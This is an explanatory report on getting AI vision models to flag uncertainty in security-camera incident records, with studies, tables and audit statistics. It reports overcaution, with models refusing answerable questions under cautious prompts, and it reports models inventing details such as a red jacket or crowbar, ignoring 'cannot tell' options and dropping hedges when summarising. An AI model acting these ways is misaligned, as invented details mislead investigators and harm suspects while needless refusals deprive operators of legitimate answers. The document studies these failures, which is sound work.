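Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't "know when it does not know", and compares a 67 per cent cut in frames with a 3.3 per cent fall in average stated confidence. That comparison is too harsh because neighbouring frames repeat one another, so losing two-thirds of them doesn't mean losing two-thirds of the evidence. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and average stated confidence by 2.8, which is a reasonable match. The threshold also worked, since the share of wrong answers among those that passed it stayed the same.

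The token-probability test better supports the conclusion. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3 per cent, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 87.1 to 86.1 per cent. Some of the questions were about events in the missing half. A gate that relied on token probabilities would still have let through most of the answers it had accepted before, and more of the answers it let through would have been wrong.

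Ortiz found that heavier image compression raised the error rate by only 0.6 points. The study did not cover darkness, infrared light or distant figures, so it does not show that a threshold set in daylight will hold in a car park at night.

### Questions that the picture cannot answer

A gate checks an answer after the model has produced it. The model could also decline on its own, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested how often models do. Its test collection, VAD-R, contains 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half can't be answered from the photograph, mostly because the relevant object is too small or hidden. A filter removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable.

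When eight open models received only the picture and the question, they declined to answer an average of 11.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Three commercial models averaged 16.3 per cent. The researchers He and Chen then asked the models whether a viewer could reliably answer each question from the image. The open models recognised 78.0 per cent of the unanswerable questions and the commercial ones 94.9 per cent. But both groups also wrongly classed many answerable questions as unanswerable. The commercial models accepted only 68.4 per cent of the answerable questions, down from 98.0 per cent.

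Applied to 1,000 questions of which 300 are unanswerable, the commercial models' rates would give these results:

| Method | Unanswerable questions that get an answer | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question directly | 251 | 14 |
| First ask whether the picture can settle it | 15 | 221 |

The extra question would prevent 236 unsupported answers but also block 207 legitimate ones. That seems worthwhile for an incident record, because a guard can open the clip to find a missing colour but has no reason to check a wrong one. The two requests can go to any model that accepts a prompt.

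The models' internal states also differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. He and Chen averaged the internal states for each kind and drew a line between the two averages. A new question's position along this line showed which kind it resembled. In one small open model, this score had an AUROC of 90 per cent even when the model was simply answering, and in a larger one it reached almost 95 per cent. A measure based on disagreement among repeated answers reached about 69 per cent.

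So the models contained information about whether the picture was sufficient, but it rarely affected their answers. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering too heavily, though they didn't test this. The abstention rates are also low partly because they filtered the collection to keep only the hardest third of the questions. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and a person who reviewed 100 of them confirmed 93.

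He and Chen trained two open models to write a one-letter decision, "answerable" or "unanswerable", before anything else. The smaller model correctly chose between answering and abstaining on 86.3 per cent of VAD-R questions, up from 56.7. On two other collections it improved much less, from 53.3 to 56.8 per cent and from 50.6 to 55.4. The model had mainly learned to recognise the kinds of unanswerable question in its training data, so an operator who trains a model this way would need examples from the cameras it will be used with.

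### Hidden objects and misleading angles

Abstaining more often helps only if the model abstains on the right questions. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in computer-generated rooms, where they could hide an object behind furniture and leave everything else unchanged. When less than 5 per cent of the object was visible, its position could not be determined reliably, so the correct answer was "Cannot determine". Such questions made up 22 per cent of the total.

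Precision here is the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% |

None of the eight models in the study exceeded 55 per cent on both the share of questions it declined when it should have and the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, but it answered almost half the questions it should have declined, and nearly four in ten of its abstentions were unnecessary. These models had "Cannot determine" among their answer options, so providing that option is not enough to prevent these errors.

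Telling GPT-5-mini to check whether the object was visible and the viewpoint reliable raised its recall on unanswerable questions from 8.4 to 30.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66.2 to 54.7 per cent. Because answerable questions were much more common, the number of correct answers lost was greater than the number of justified abstentions gained.

The models did even worse when the evidence was misleading instead of missing. Zhang and colleagues moved the camera so that the apparent sizes of two objects no longer matched their real sizes, and asked how the real sizes compared. In just over half the pairs, the objects were the same size. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 6.2 per cent of these questions and followed the misleading appearance on 68.4 per cent. The problem also occurred with real photographs. GPT-5-mini was tested on 35 pairs of objects, each photographed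 from two positions, and gave contradictory answers about the sizes of 30 pairs. Each contradiction meant that at least one answer was wrong, because objects don't change size when the camera moves. In an incident record, this weakness could affect descriptions such as "the taller of the two men".

More evidence helped the model more than caution did. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged sizes correctly 25 per cent of the time, and 51 per cent when it received a second, less misleading view of the same objects. A business with two cameras covering a car park could send the model both views before accepting its answer.

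### Steering a model towards abstention

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activations without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others that were more active when it correctly answered. As the model read a new question, their method strengthened three of the abstention features and weakened three of the answering features, making larger changes when the model already showed signs of abstaining.

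They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with a collection of altered questions and images called UNK-VQA. The last column gives the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only if both accuracies are:

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Right to abstain | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
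| Best confidence threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Dr. No scored highest, but only 1.4 points above the best threshold and half a point above simpler steering. Thresholds on token probabilities worked clearly better on questions where the researchers had removed the correct option. Cloud customers also can't use Dr. No, because it changes activations inside the model.

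Instructing a model to be careful can reduce the number of correct answers it gives. LLaVA 1.6 refused nearly everything when given such an instruction, and the newer commercial models in the other two studies also lost correct answers when a prompt encouraged them to abstain. Anyone who adds such an instruction should measure coverage before and after.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who tries many thresholds on test clips and keeps the best-looking one will probably overestimate how well it works, because luck helps decide which looks best. Conformal methods correct for this. The version that suits abstention, conformal risk control, works like this:

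1. Collect a calibration set of n clips similar to those the system will meet, and have people record what each clip shows. If a clip can't settle the colour, any colour counts as wrong.
2. Run the model on every clip and store its answer and confidence score.
3. For each possible threshold, give a clip a loss of 1 if the system would have answered and been wrong, and 0 if it would have been right or abstained. The average of these losses is the empirical risk.
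4. Choose the lowest threshold for which n/(n+1) × empirical risk + 1/(n+1) is no higher than the target.

If k clips have a loss of 1, the sum in the last step is simply (k + 1) / (n + 1). Suppose the 1,000 jacket questions serve as the calibration set and the target is 2 per cent. The threshold with 700 answers and 21 errors could then be one of four candidates:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | (k + 1) / (n + 1) | Selective risk |
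|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 850 | 60 | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 21 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 0.85 | 640 | 17 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.3% |

The rule selects 0.85. It works because adding 1 to the number of errors counts the next clip as an error. Even in that worst case, the average loss over all 1,001 clips stays within the target. If the clips are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new clip is no more likely to be one of the errors than any other, so its expected loss is also at most 2 per cent. The full proof also relies on the fact that raising the threshold can never turn an abstention into a wrong answer.

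A strict target also requires a lot of labelled data. Even with no errors on n labelled clips, the rule requires 1 / (n + 1) to be no higher than the target, so a target of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 clips.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2 per cent is the chance that the system answers and is wrong, averaged over all clips, including those on which it abstains. The error rate among the entries that reach the log is higher, at 2.7 per cent in the example. If the system answered on only 10 per cent of clips and gave wrong answers on 2 per cent of all clips, the log's error rate would be 20 per cent. The rule can't use this error rate, the selective risk, instead, because raising the threshold sometimes removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, and selective risk then rises. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky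 set can produce a threshold that is too low.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to footage from one camera at night. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 calibration clips are infrared night footage, and at the chosen threshold the system names a colour in nine of them. All nine answers are unsupported. The system makes another eight errors in 631 daytime answers. The total of 17 errors meets the target, but selective risk is 1.3 per cent by day and 100 per cent at night.

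In winter, half the clips might be infrared. If the system behaves as before, it will give about 45 unsupported answers per 500 infrared clips and four per 500 daytime clips. The risk is then 4.9 per cent, more than twice the target, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The guarantee doesn't apply because the clips are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. It also doesn't apply after the provider updates the model.

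An operator can calibrate day and night separately. If the operator calibrates on the 100 infrared clips alone, with a 2 per cent target, the rule permits one wrong answer, so the system would have to decline to name a colour in at least 99 of them. This solves the problem for infrared footage as a whole, but a guarantee for one camera would need labelled clips from that camera.

### Filtering a description claim by claim

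Withholding a whole camera description because of one doubtful word would waste the rest of it. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Li, Yan and colleagues introduced ConfLVLM, a method that splits a model's text into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. A conformal procedure sets the threshold from descriptions that people have already checked.

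In the guard's log, the man might score 0.99, the jacket 0.93, the crowbar 0.62 and the colour red 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the entry becomes "a man in a jacket". To calibrate the filter, one can assign a loss of 1 to any filtered description that still contains a false claim. Raising the threshold only deletes claims, so it can never increase this loss, and the conformal rule works as before.

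Li and colleagues report that the method reduced the error rate of LLaVA-1.5's scene descriptions from 87.8 to 10.0 per cent. They also tested it on radiology reports and documents, but not on security footage. The method works with cloud models because it can use any confidence score, including one from a separate checker. The guarantee still holds if the score is unreliable, but the filter then deletes many true claims along with the false ones. The filter can't add a second person whom the description left out, and it might delete the mention of a crowbar that was really there.

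Ortiz describes a related method, Selective Conformal Risk Control, also from 2025. It rejects uncertain inputs, then gives a set of possible answers for each remaining input instead of a single answer. For an object held by a distant figure, the set might be "crowbar or umbrella", which gives an investigator more information than an abstention and is less misleading than "crowbar" alone.

Ortiz objects that conformal methods control only average risk, while someone reading a log wants to know whether a particular clip supports a particular claim. Ortiz proposes a cap, called a warrant, that limits the confidence in each answer to what the available evidence could justify. For the colour of a jacket in an infrared clip, the warrant would be no higher than the accuracy of a guess. Ortiz has not yet built a system that calculates warrants.

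## Input checks and record forms that allow "cannot tell"

Ortiz's cap on confidence is still a proposal, but in a few cases ordinary software can set such a limit without any model. For example, if the camera was in infrared mode, the program can leave out the question about the jacket's colour.

The checks and the record form described here are design proposals. Studies of other material support parts of them, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole design on security footage.

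### Checks before the model runs

Software should first confirm that there is a picture to describe. It can decode every frame, check the number of frames and their times against the clip, and reject any frame that is a single shade throughout. If a check fails, the software logs an error and sends no request, so the model can't describe a clip it never received. A picture can still get lost on the provider's side. To detect this, the software could print a random four-digit code in a margin added to the copy it sends, and ask the model to repeat the code. A model without the picture would guess correctly about once in 10,000 tries. This check would not catch a wrong clip or a lens covered by a spider's web.

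Colour needs a separate check. Many cameras report when they are in night mode, and software can also test whether the red, green and blue values are almost equal everywhere except in a coloured caption. If the footage has no colour, the software leaves colour out of its request to the model and fills in that field itself. This keeps "red" out of the colour field, but the model could still write "high-visibility vest" in the garment field. The check also misses daytime footage with false colours, for instance from a stuck infrared filter.

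For fine details, the software needs an estimate of pixel density. If a person is about 1.7 metres tall and a detection program draws a box around them, then

pixels per metre ≈ height of the box in pixels / 1.7

A box 159 pixels high gives about 94 pixels per metre, the density at 10.8 metres from the simulated camera described earlier. Below a set density, the software skips the question about what kind of object the person is holding. If it shrinks frames before sending them, it has to calculate density from the shrunken size. The density estimate is too low for someone who is crouching, so the software withholds clear details. It is too high if the box includes a second person, which lets doubtful details through.

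In 52 per cent of the unanswerable questions that He and Chen collected, the relevant part of the picture was too small or lacked resolution. Something hid it in 44 per cent, and it lay beyond the edge in 11 per cent. Some questions fell into more than one group, and the shares are approximate because an AI model assigned the labels. A pixel check therefore probably deals with a common problem, but the model must still recognise when something is hidden.

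| Check | What it prevents | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Frames arrive and decode | Descriptions of missing images | The wrong clip, a covered lens |
| No colour questions in infrared mode | Guessed colours | False colours by day, colour implied by other words |
| Minimum pixels per metre | Guesses about distant details | Blur, hidden hands, a badly drawn box |

### Four values for each detail

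Once the footage has passed these checks, the model could still return a sentence such as "a man in a red jacket carrying a crowbar", which has no place for doubt about a single word. A form with one field per detail does. For an object in the right hand, the field would take one of four values:

- **Seen:** the frames show an object in the hand.
- **Looked for and not seen:** the hand is clear enough to judge, and it is empty.
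- **Not visible:** the model looked, but the hand is hidden, cut off or too blurred.
- **Not assessed:** nobody asked, or a check blocked the question.

Researchers already use forms with some of these features. *Choose What Returns* (2026), a paper on video generation, includes one for describing a person in an image. The model must record whether the head, torso and hands are visible before it describes clothes, and it must not conclude that someone has no hat when the picture cuts off the top of the head. For headgear, "none visible" and "unknown" are separate answers.

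*In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) is about recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras. On its form, the model has to write "unknown" if a feature is "absent or unclear", so a woman without a bag gets the same entry as one whose bag is behind a wall. This may do little harm when matching pictures, but an incident record would no longer distinguish empty hands from hidden ones. If the car-park suspect's hands were plainly empty, leaving the field blank would discard evidence in his favour.

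Merging unclear and unassessed cases into "no" can overstate how often workers break a rule. Suppose a factory checks 200 clips for safety helmets. In 120 the worker wears one, in 20 the worker's head is clearly bare, in 40 something hides the head, and in 20 the software did not assess it. Of the 140 clips with a clear answer, 14 per cent show a worker without a helmet. A database with only "yes" and "no" would report 80 of 200 without one, or 40 per cent, and a manager might discipline workers whose heads the camera never recorded.

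A "cannot tell" answer can be lost long after the model has correctly given it, when someone exports the records to a spreadsheet or a system with a yes-or-no column. Storing the four values as words makes this less likely, and the export program can block their conversion to yes or no.

### A form can make guessing worse

Giving a model an honest option doesn't mean that it will choose it. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 language models social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty field, or in a form that required an answer. The figures are the share of answers that invented a reaction:

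| Model | Prose | Form with an honest option | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, a model could avoid inventing something only by breaking the rules of the form, so the results are less surprising than they look. Haiku broke the rules every time and Opus did so in 39 of 53 trials, which ordinary software would register as a crash. The middle column matters more for record design. GPT-5.5 and Opus reliably used the "cannot tell" option, but two of the open models guessed more often in the form than in prose. Replacing free text with fields could therefore add false details if the operator chooses the wrong model.

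Usman also found that the type of field mattered. In a second test, support tickets recorded that a customer had called but contained no transcript. When a required field had a fixed list of moods, GPT-5.5 chose one for the customer all 20 times. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote each time that no quotation was available. A colour field usually has a fixed list, so it needs a "cannot tell" option more than a free-text field does.

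An instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of six models when the form required an answer, though Usman ran only ten trials per model. This is a reason to block the colour question in software rather than only tell the model not to answer it. All the tests used text. Usman expects similar results for incident reports but has not tested them.

There is less evidence for forms filled in from pictures. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Iwanowski and Gahbler, in which forcing structured answers in an object-location task could lead models to invent objects that fitted the structure. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured answers about images, the prompt requires the model to enter the first value on the list when it can't extract a required value and the form sets no default. The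 colour list in *Choose What Returns* starts with "red", so a system that applied this rule to such a list would record every jacket of unreadable colour as red, the colour in the guard's log. Setting "not assessed" as the default would avoid this.

The order of the fields may help too. A model writes its answers one after another, so a field for visibility should come before the field for the detail itself. The benefit of asking first whether the picture suffices varied between models in the tests by He and Chen, which used separate questions, not a form. These are the results for colours, materials and other attributes:

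| Model | Declines unanswerable questions, asked directly | Declines them when asked if the picture suffices | Accepts answerable questions when asked if the picture suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2% | 67% | 93% |

The last column follows from the published accuracies, since half the questions were answerable. With only 84 attribute questions, differences of a few points mean little. An operator would lose half the usable details with Haiku because it is so cautious, while GPT-5.4-mini would let through a third of the unsupported ones.

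Anyone who measures how often a model declines to answer has to decide what counts as declining. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, counts a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. Likewise, "He appears to be carrying a crowbar" should be recorded under "seen" and checked in the same way as "He is carrying a crowbar".

### Coarser claims

A model that can't justify "navy hooded jacket" doesn't have to give up on clothing. Every navy hooded jacket is also a dark upper garment, so the coarser claim can't be less probable than the finer one. Suppose a daylight clip supports these probabilities:

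| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Navy hooded jacket | 55% |
| Dark jacket | 85% |
| Dark upper garment | 97% |

With a threshold of 95 per cent, the software would record "dark upper garment". If a model gives a more specific claim a higher score than the more general one, its scores are inconsistent and the software shouldn't rely on them. In infrared footage, where black cloth can look light, the software can record only "upper garment".

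*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) includes prompts of this kind for naming what a picture shows. One tells the model to give "a more general but correct label" when it isn't confident about a specific one, and "None" if it can't give any correct label. Nobody seems to have tried such prompts on clothing in security footage.

A coarse claim narrows a search less than a detailed one. Among 500 people near the car park, ten might wear navy hooded jackets and 200 might wear something dark. But if the wanted man is wearing a black coat, of these two searches only the one for a dark upper garment will include him.

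The same restraint applies to an object's purpose. "Long object in right hand" is an observation, while "weapon" adds a judgment about what the object is for. The form should keep the two apart and leave the judgment to a named person. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system for passing information between people through language models, whose storage format didn't adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims. The system then presented all of them with equal confidence.

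Models can learn to split an answer in this way. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) describes test questions with two parts, one that can be answered from the picture and one that can't. The model is expected to answer the first part and decline the second. For the car park, such an answer would be "The person is holding a long object, but the picture doesn't show what it is for."

### Linking a claim to a frame and region

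Each detail marked "seen" should come with a frame time and the coordinates of a box within that frame, so that a reviewer who reads that a man held a crowbar can go straight to his hand. The software can check that the frame exists and that the box lies inside it, but it can't check whether the box shows a crowbar.

Text is easier to check. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool that comments on students' essays and may quote a passage with each question. Its server compares every quotation with the essay and drops any that doesn't match exactly. A report-writing tool that works from audio could check quotations against the transcript the same way, though this wouldn't catch errors in the transcript.

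A model may also supply a box for something that isn't there. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) tested descriptions that resembled a photograph's content but matched nothing in it. A model that had to give coordinates almost never declined. When asked first whether the described thing was present, it rejected 88 per cent of these descriptions. The form should therefore put the question of whether an object is present before the question of where it is, though some false boxes will remain.

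Cloud customers can add a second program that looks for the object independently. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that a single detection can come from background texture or the wording of the search. Their method searches for each object with four phrases, such as "a photo of" the object and the object "in the scene", and checks whether the resulting boxes overlap. On 500 photographs, it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions with a false object from 49.4 to 32.8 per cent.

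The usual measure of overlap is

intersection over union = area shared by both boxes / total area they cover

With this measure, a small shift between boxes sharply lowers the score for a thin object. At 10.8 metres, an upright crowbar fills a box of about 2 by 56 pixels. If a second box of the same size is one pixel to the side, the two share 56 pixels and together cover 168, so the score is only a third. A strict check might therefore reject a real crowbar. It might also accept an umbrella, because all four searches for "crowbar" could land on the same long object, and their agreement would show only that something is there, not what it is.

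### The car-park record, field by field

Suppose the figure is 10.8 metres from the camera and really is holding something. The software sends six stills. It requires 80 pixels per metre to record that a hand holds an object and 250 to name the object. These limits are placeholders, and an operator would need tests on its own cameras to set them. In place of "a man in a red jacket carrying a crowbar", the log would contain:

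| Field | Entry | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Six stills decoded, infrared mode | Software checks |
| Person | Seen: one person | Stills 1–6, whole figure |
| Other people in the open area | Looked for and not seen | Stills 1–6 |
| Other people behind the cars | Not visible | The cars block the view |
| Upper garment | Seen: long sleeves | Still 3, torso and arms |
| Garment colour and tone | Not assessed | Infrared mode |
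| Right hand | Seen: long object | Still 4, area around the hand |
| Type of object | Not assessed | 94 pixels per metre, limit 250 |
| Left hand | Not visible | Behind a car in every still |
| Movement | Seen: changes position between two parked cars | Stills 1–6 |
| Contact with a car | Not visible | Gaps between the stills |
| Interpretation | Empty until a named person adds one | No model output allowed |

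The entry uses "person" because the form doesn't require the model to guess someone's sex from a distant outline. The two fields for other people make clear that a companion could have been hidden behind a car, a possibility the original sentence left out.

The form is certain to keep "red" out of the record if the infrared check works and no other field accepts colour words. It also keeps out "crowbar" at this distance. It can't guarantee that the long object exists. If the man's hands are empty, the correct entry is "looked for and not seen". A model could wrongly enter "seen" instead, but the reviewer would know which still image to open.

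### How summaries remove the doubt

People will still want a sentence for the police report. A fixed template can produce one from the fields: "One person with a long object in the right hand; type of object not assessed." If a language model writes the sentence instead, it may leave out the uncertainty.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether language models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite medical records. They marked 9,184 expressions, such as "possible pneumonia", in 1,200 documents on a scale from definitely absent to merely something to check. Three models then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the expressions into definite statements. Telling them to keep uncertain statements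 uncertain did not fully solve the problem. These rates are approximate, because a human check found only 82 per cent of a sample of the marked expressions correct.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that distortion of certainty accumulates when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. A guard's log that becomes a police report, then a case summary, then a note for the prosecutor is rewritten three times. If each rewrite kept the doubt in 60 per cent of the statements still marked as uncertain, and the losses were independent, only about 22 per cent of the original uncertain statements would still be marked that way in the final note (0.6³).

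A simple remedy may be to start every new document from the incident record's fields, not from the previous document. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), AI agents passed on rules they had worked out, and most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the record removed that loss. Software could also search a finished summary for colours and object names that the record doesn't list as seen. No published study seems to have tested either measure on incident records.

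*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese videos with their summaries and found that conversational hedges were rarer in the summaries, while formal ones were slightly more common. A summary of body-camera audio might likewise drop an officer's "I don't know, maybe a crowbar?" and still sound careful.

### How people read cautious descriptions

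Blind people who use image descriptions are in a similar position to a prosecutor who reads a log without the clip. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine pictures. Participants received one description for some pictures, a list of nine descriptions from three models for others, and a summary of where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed for the rest.

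| What participants received | Claims flagged per picture | Reliability rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Marked summary | 2.62 | 3.93 |

The extra suspicion was mostly justified. About three-quarters of the claims that participants flagged were incorrect or unverifiable, whether they saw one description or the marked summary. The researchers chose difficult pictures, so the ratings don't show how much people should trust an ordinary description.

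When participants had a single description, 13 of their 24 complaints were about lack of detail and only five were about hesitant wording. In *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), most participants likewise said that specific details made them trust a description more. This is a problem for the form proposed here, because some readers may trust "navy hooded jacket" more than "dark upper garment", although the less specific description is more likely to be true. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) disagreed about whether descriptions should state their uncertainty. Giving the reason for a cautious entry, such as "infrared mode", might make it look less like poor work, but that needs testing with guards and prosecutors.

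Too much caution can also make the form useless, as the earlier tests of cautious prompts suggest. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found this problem in three open models, which declined to answer some questions they had answered before, although the picture still influenced their output. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly marked almost all the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but it also marked most of the answerable ones that way, so a high rate of "not visible" answers does not prove that a model examined the picture carefully.

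If each of 200 clips a night has four "cannot tell" entries, a guard has 800 to read and will probably stop reading them. An administrator who thinks the records look incomplete might then make colour a required field, which would bring back the guesses. Counting the reasons for the entries on each camera would be more useful. If most come from infrared mode, a white lamp could restore the colours, and if most come from low pixel density, the operator could fit a longer lens or move the camera closer.

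## Checking a random sample of records by hand

To find out how many details marked "seen" are false, someone has to compare records with the source footage. Counting the "cannot tell" entries won't show this. At five minutes each, checking all 10,000 records from a busy month would take more than 800 hours. Sampled verification means checking a few hundred of them, chosen at random. Checking 600 would take about 50 hours.

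A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate across all the records, and repeated samples show whether the rate has changed. Sampling does very little to correct the log, though, because checkers only see the sampled entries. If a guard's entry mentions a crowbar that the AI invented, sampling won't catch the error unless that entry is drawn.

### Step by step

1. Decide what to count. One option is to call a record wrong if it contains at least one false detail, and another is to count every detail separately. Write the rules down, including whether an omission counts.
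2. List every record from the month and have software draw from the list at random. Keep all the footage until the check is over.
3. Give the checker the clip without the model's text. The checker fills in the same form as the model, with the same four values.
4. Show the checker the model's text and compare the two versions field by field. If only the model mentioned a detail, the checker goes back to the footage to look for it.
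5. Have a second checker repeat some of the records independently. Where the two disagree, a third person decides.
6. Compare the result with a limit set before the draw, and take the action agreed on in advance.

Counting details adds less information than one might expect, because details in the same record share a camera, a light level and a run of the model. If 300 records contain 12 details each, the checker judges 3,600 details. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the count by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of details per record and r is the correlation between errors in the same record. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 3.2, and the 3,600 details give about as much information as 1,125 independent ones.

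The second step needs a complete list, which some police departments can't produce. EFF (2025) found no way to export a list of all the reports written with Draft One, the audio-based tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said in response to a records request that they could not list theirs. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office requires a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-assisted report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. A required label can therefore make an audit possible even if readers ignore it.

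How records are drawn also affects what the result describes. *APD Body Worn Camera Compliance Part 1*, a police body camera audit from the City of Aurora, Colorado, used 100 randomly selected videos, with only one per officer. This covers many officers, but an officer who records 200 videos a month counts no more than one who records 20. A plain average of the results therefore describes the typical officer better than the typical video.

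Describing the clip before reading the AI description protects the checker from suggestion, since someone who has just read "crowbar" is more likely to see one in a dark line beside a man's leg. It also helps the checker notice omissions, such as a second person at the edge of the picture.

Agreement between two checkers can look better than it is when errors are rare. If both marked 5 per cent of records as wrong purely at random, they would still agree on 90.5 per cent of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

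kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 95 per cent of records, kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa this low often means the rules are unclear, for example about whether "dark jacket" counts as false when the jacket is mid-grey.

### How many records to check

Suppose the checkers find no errors at all in n records. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

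(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3 / n. After 300 records without an error, the rate is probably below about 1 per cent, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95 per cent of such samples. A supervisor who looks at 20 reports and finds nothing wrong can rule out only rates above 14 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 records without an error.

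When the checkers do expect errors, the sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

To estimate a rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points, reviewers need to check 457 records. Halving the margin to 1 point takes about four times as many, 1,825. The size of the archive hardly matters, so 457 records are enough for 10,000 clips or a million.

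### One month, day and night

Daytime and infrared footage cause different errors, so it makes sense to sample them separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose the car-park system writes 8,000 records by day and 2,000 by night, and the checkers draw 300 from each group:

| Group | Records | Checked | Wrong | Estimated rate | Estimated wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
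| Day | 8,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 160 |
| Night | 2,000 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 51 | 4.6% | 460 |

Dividing 51 by 600 would give 8.5 per cent. That is too high, because half the sample comes from the night and only a fifth of the records do. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the records: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. The margin is

1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300 + 0.2² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

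The log therefore contains between 310 and 610 wrong records, most likely about 460. The checkers have found 51 of them, so about 409 remain in the log unidentified.

If the operator had set a single limit of 5 per cent, the month would pass even though the error rate in the night records is far above that. Separate limits would prevent this and show where further checking would find the most errors. Checking the remaining 1,700 night records should find about 255 more errors, compared with only about 154 in the remaining 7,700 daytime records.

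If a provider's update doubled both error rates, a sample of the same size the next month would show a statistically significant rise about 94 per cent of the time. A rise from 4.6 to 5.5 per cent would usually go unnoticed. Sending the new version of the model the 600 clips that people have already described is a more sensitive test, and the checkers then only have to compare its text with their own notes.

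### Planting errors to test the checkers

Checkers overlook errors too, as the experiments with police officers suggest. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong records, the corrected error rate is 4.6 / 0.8, or 5.75 per cent. This assumes that they never mark a correct record as wrong. A more general correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, allows for both kinds of mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it for AI judges, but it works for people as well:

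true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong records that the checkers catch, and specificity is the share of correct ones that they accept. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong records but also reject 1 per cent of the correct ones, the formula gives 4.6 per cent again, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. Correcting for missed errors alone can therefore make an estimate worse.

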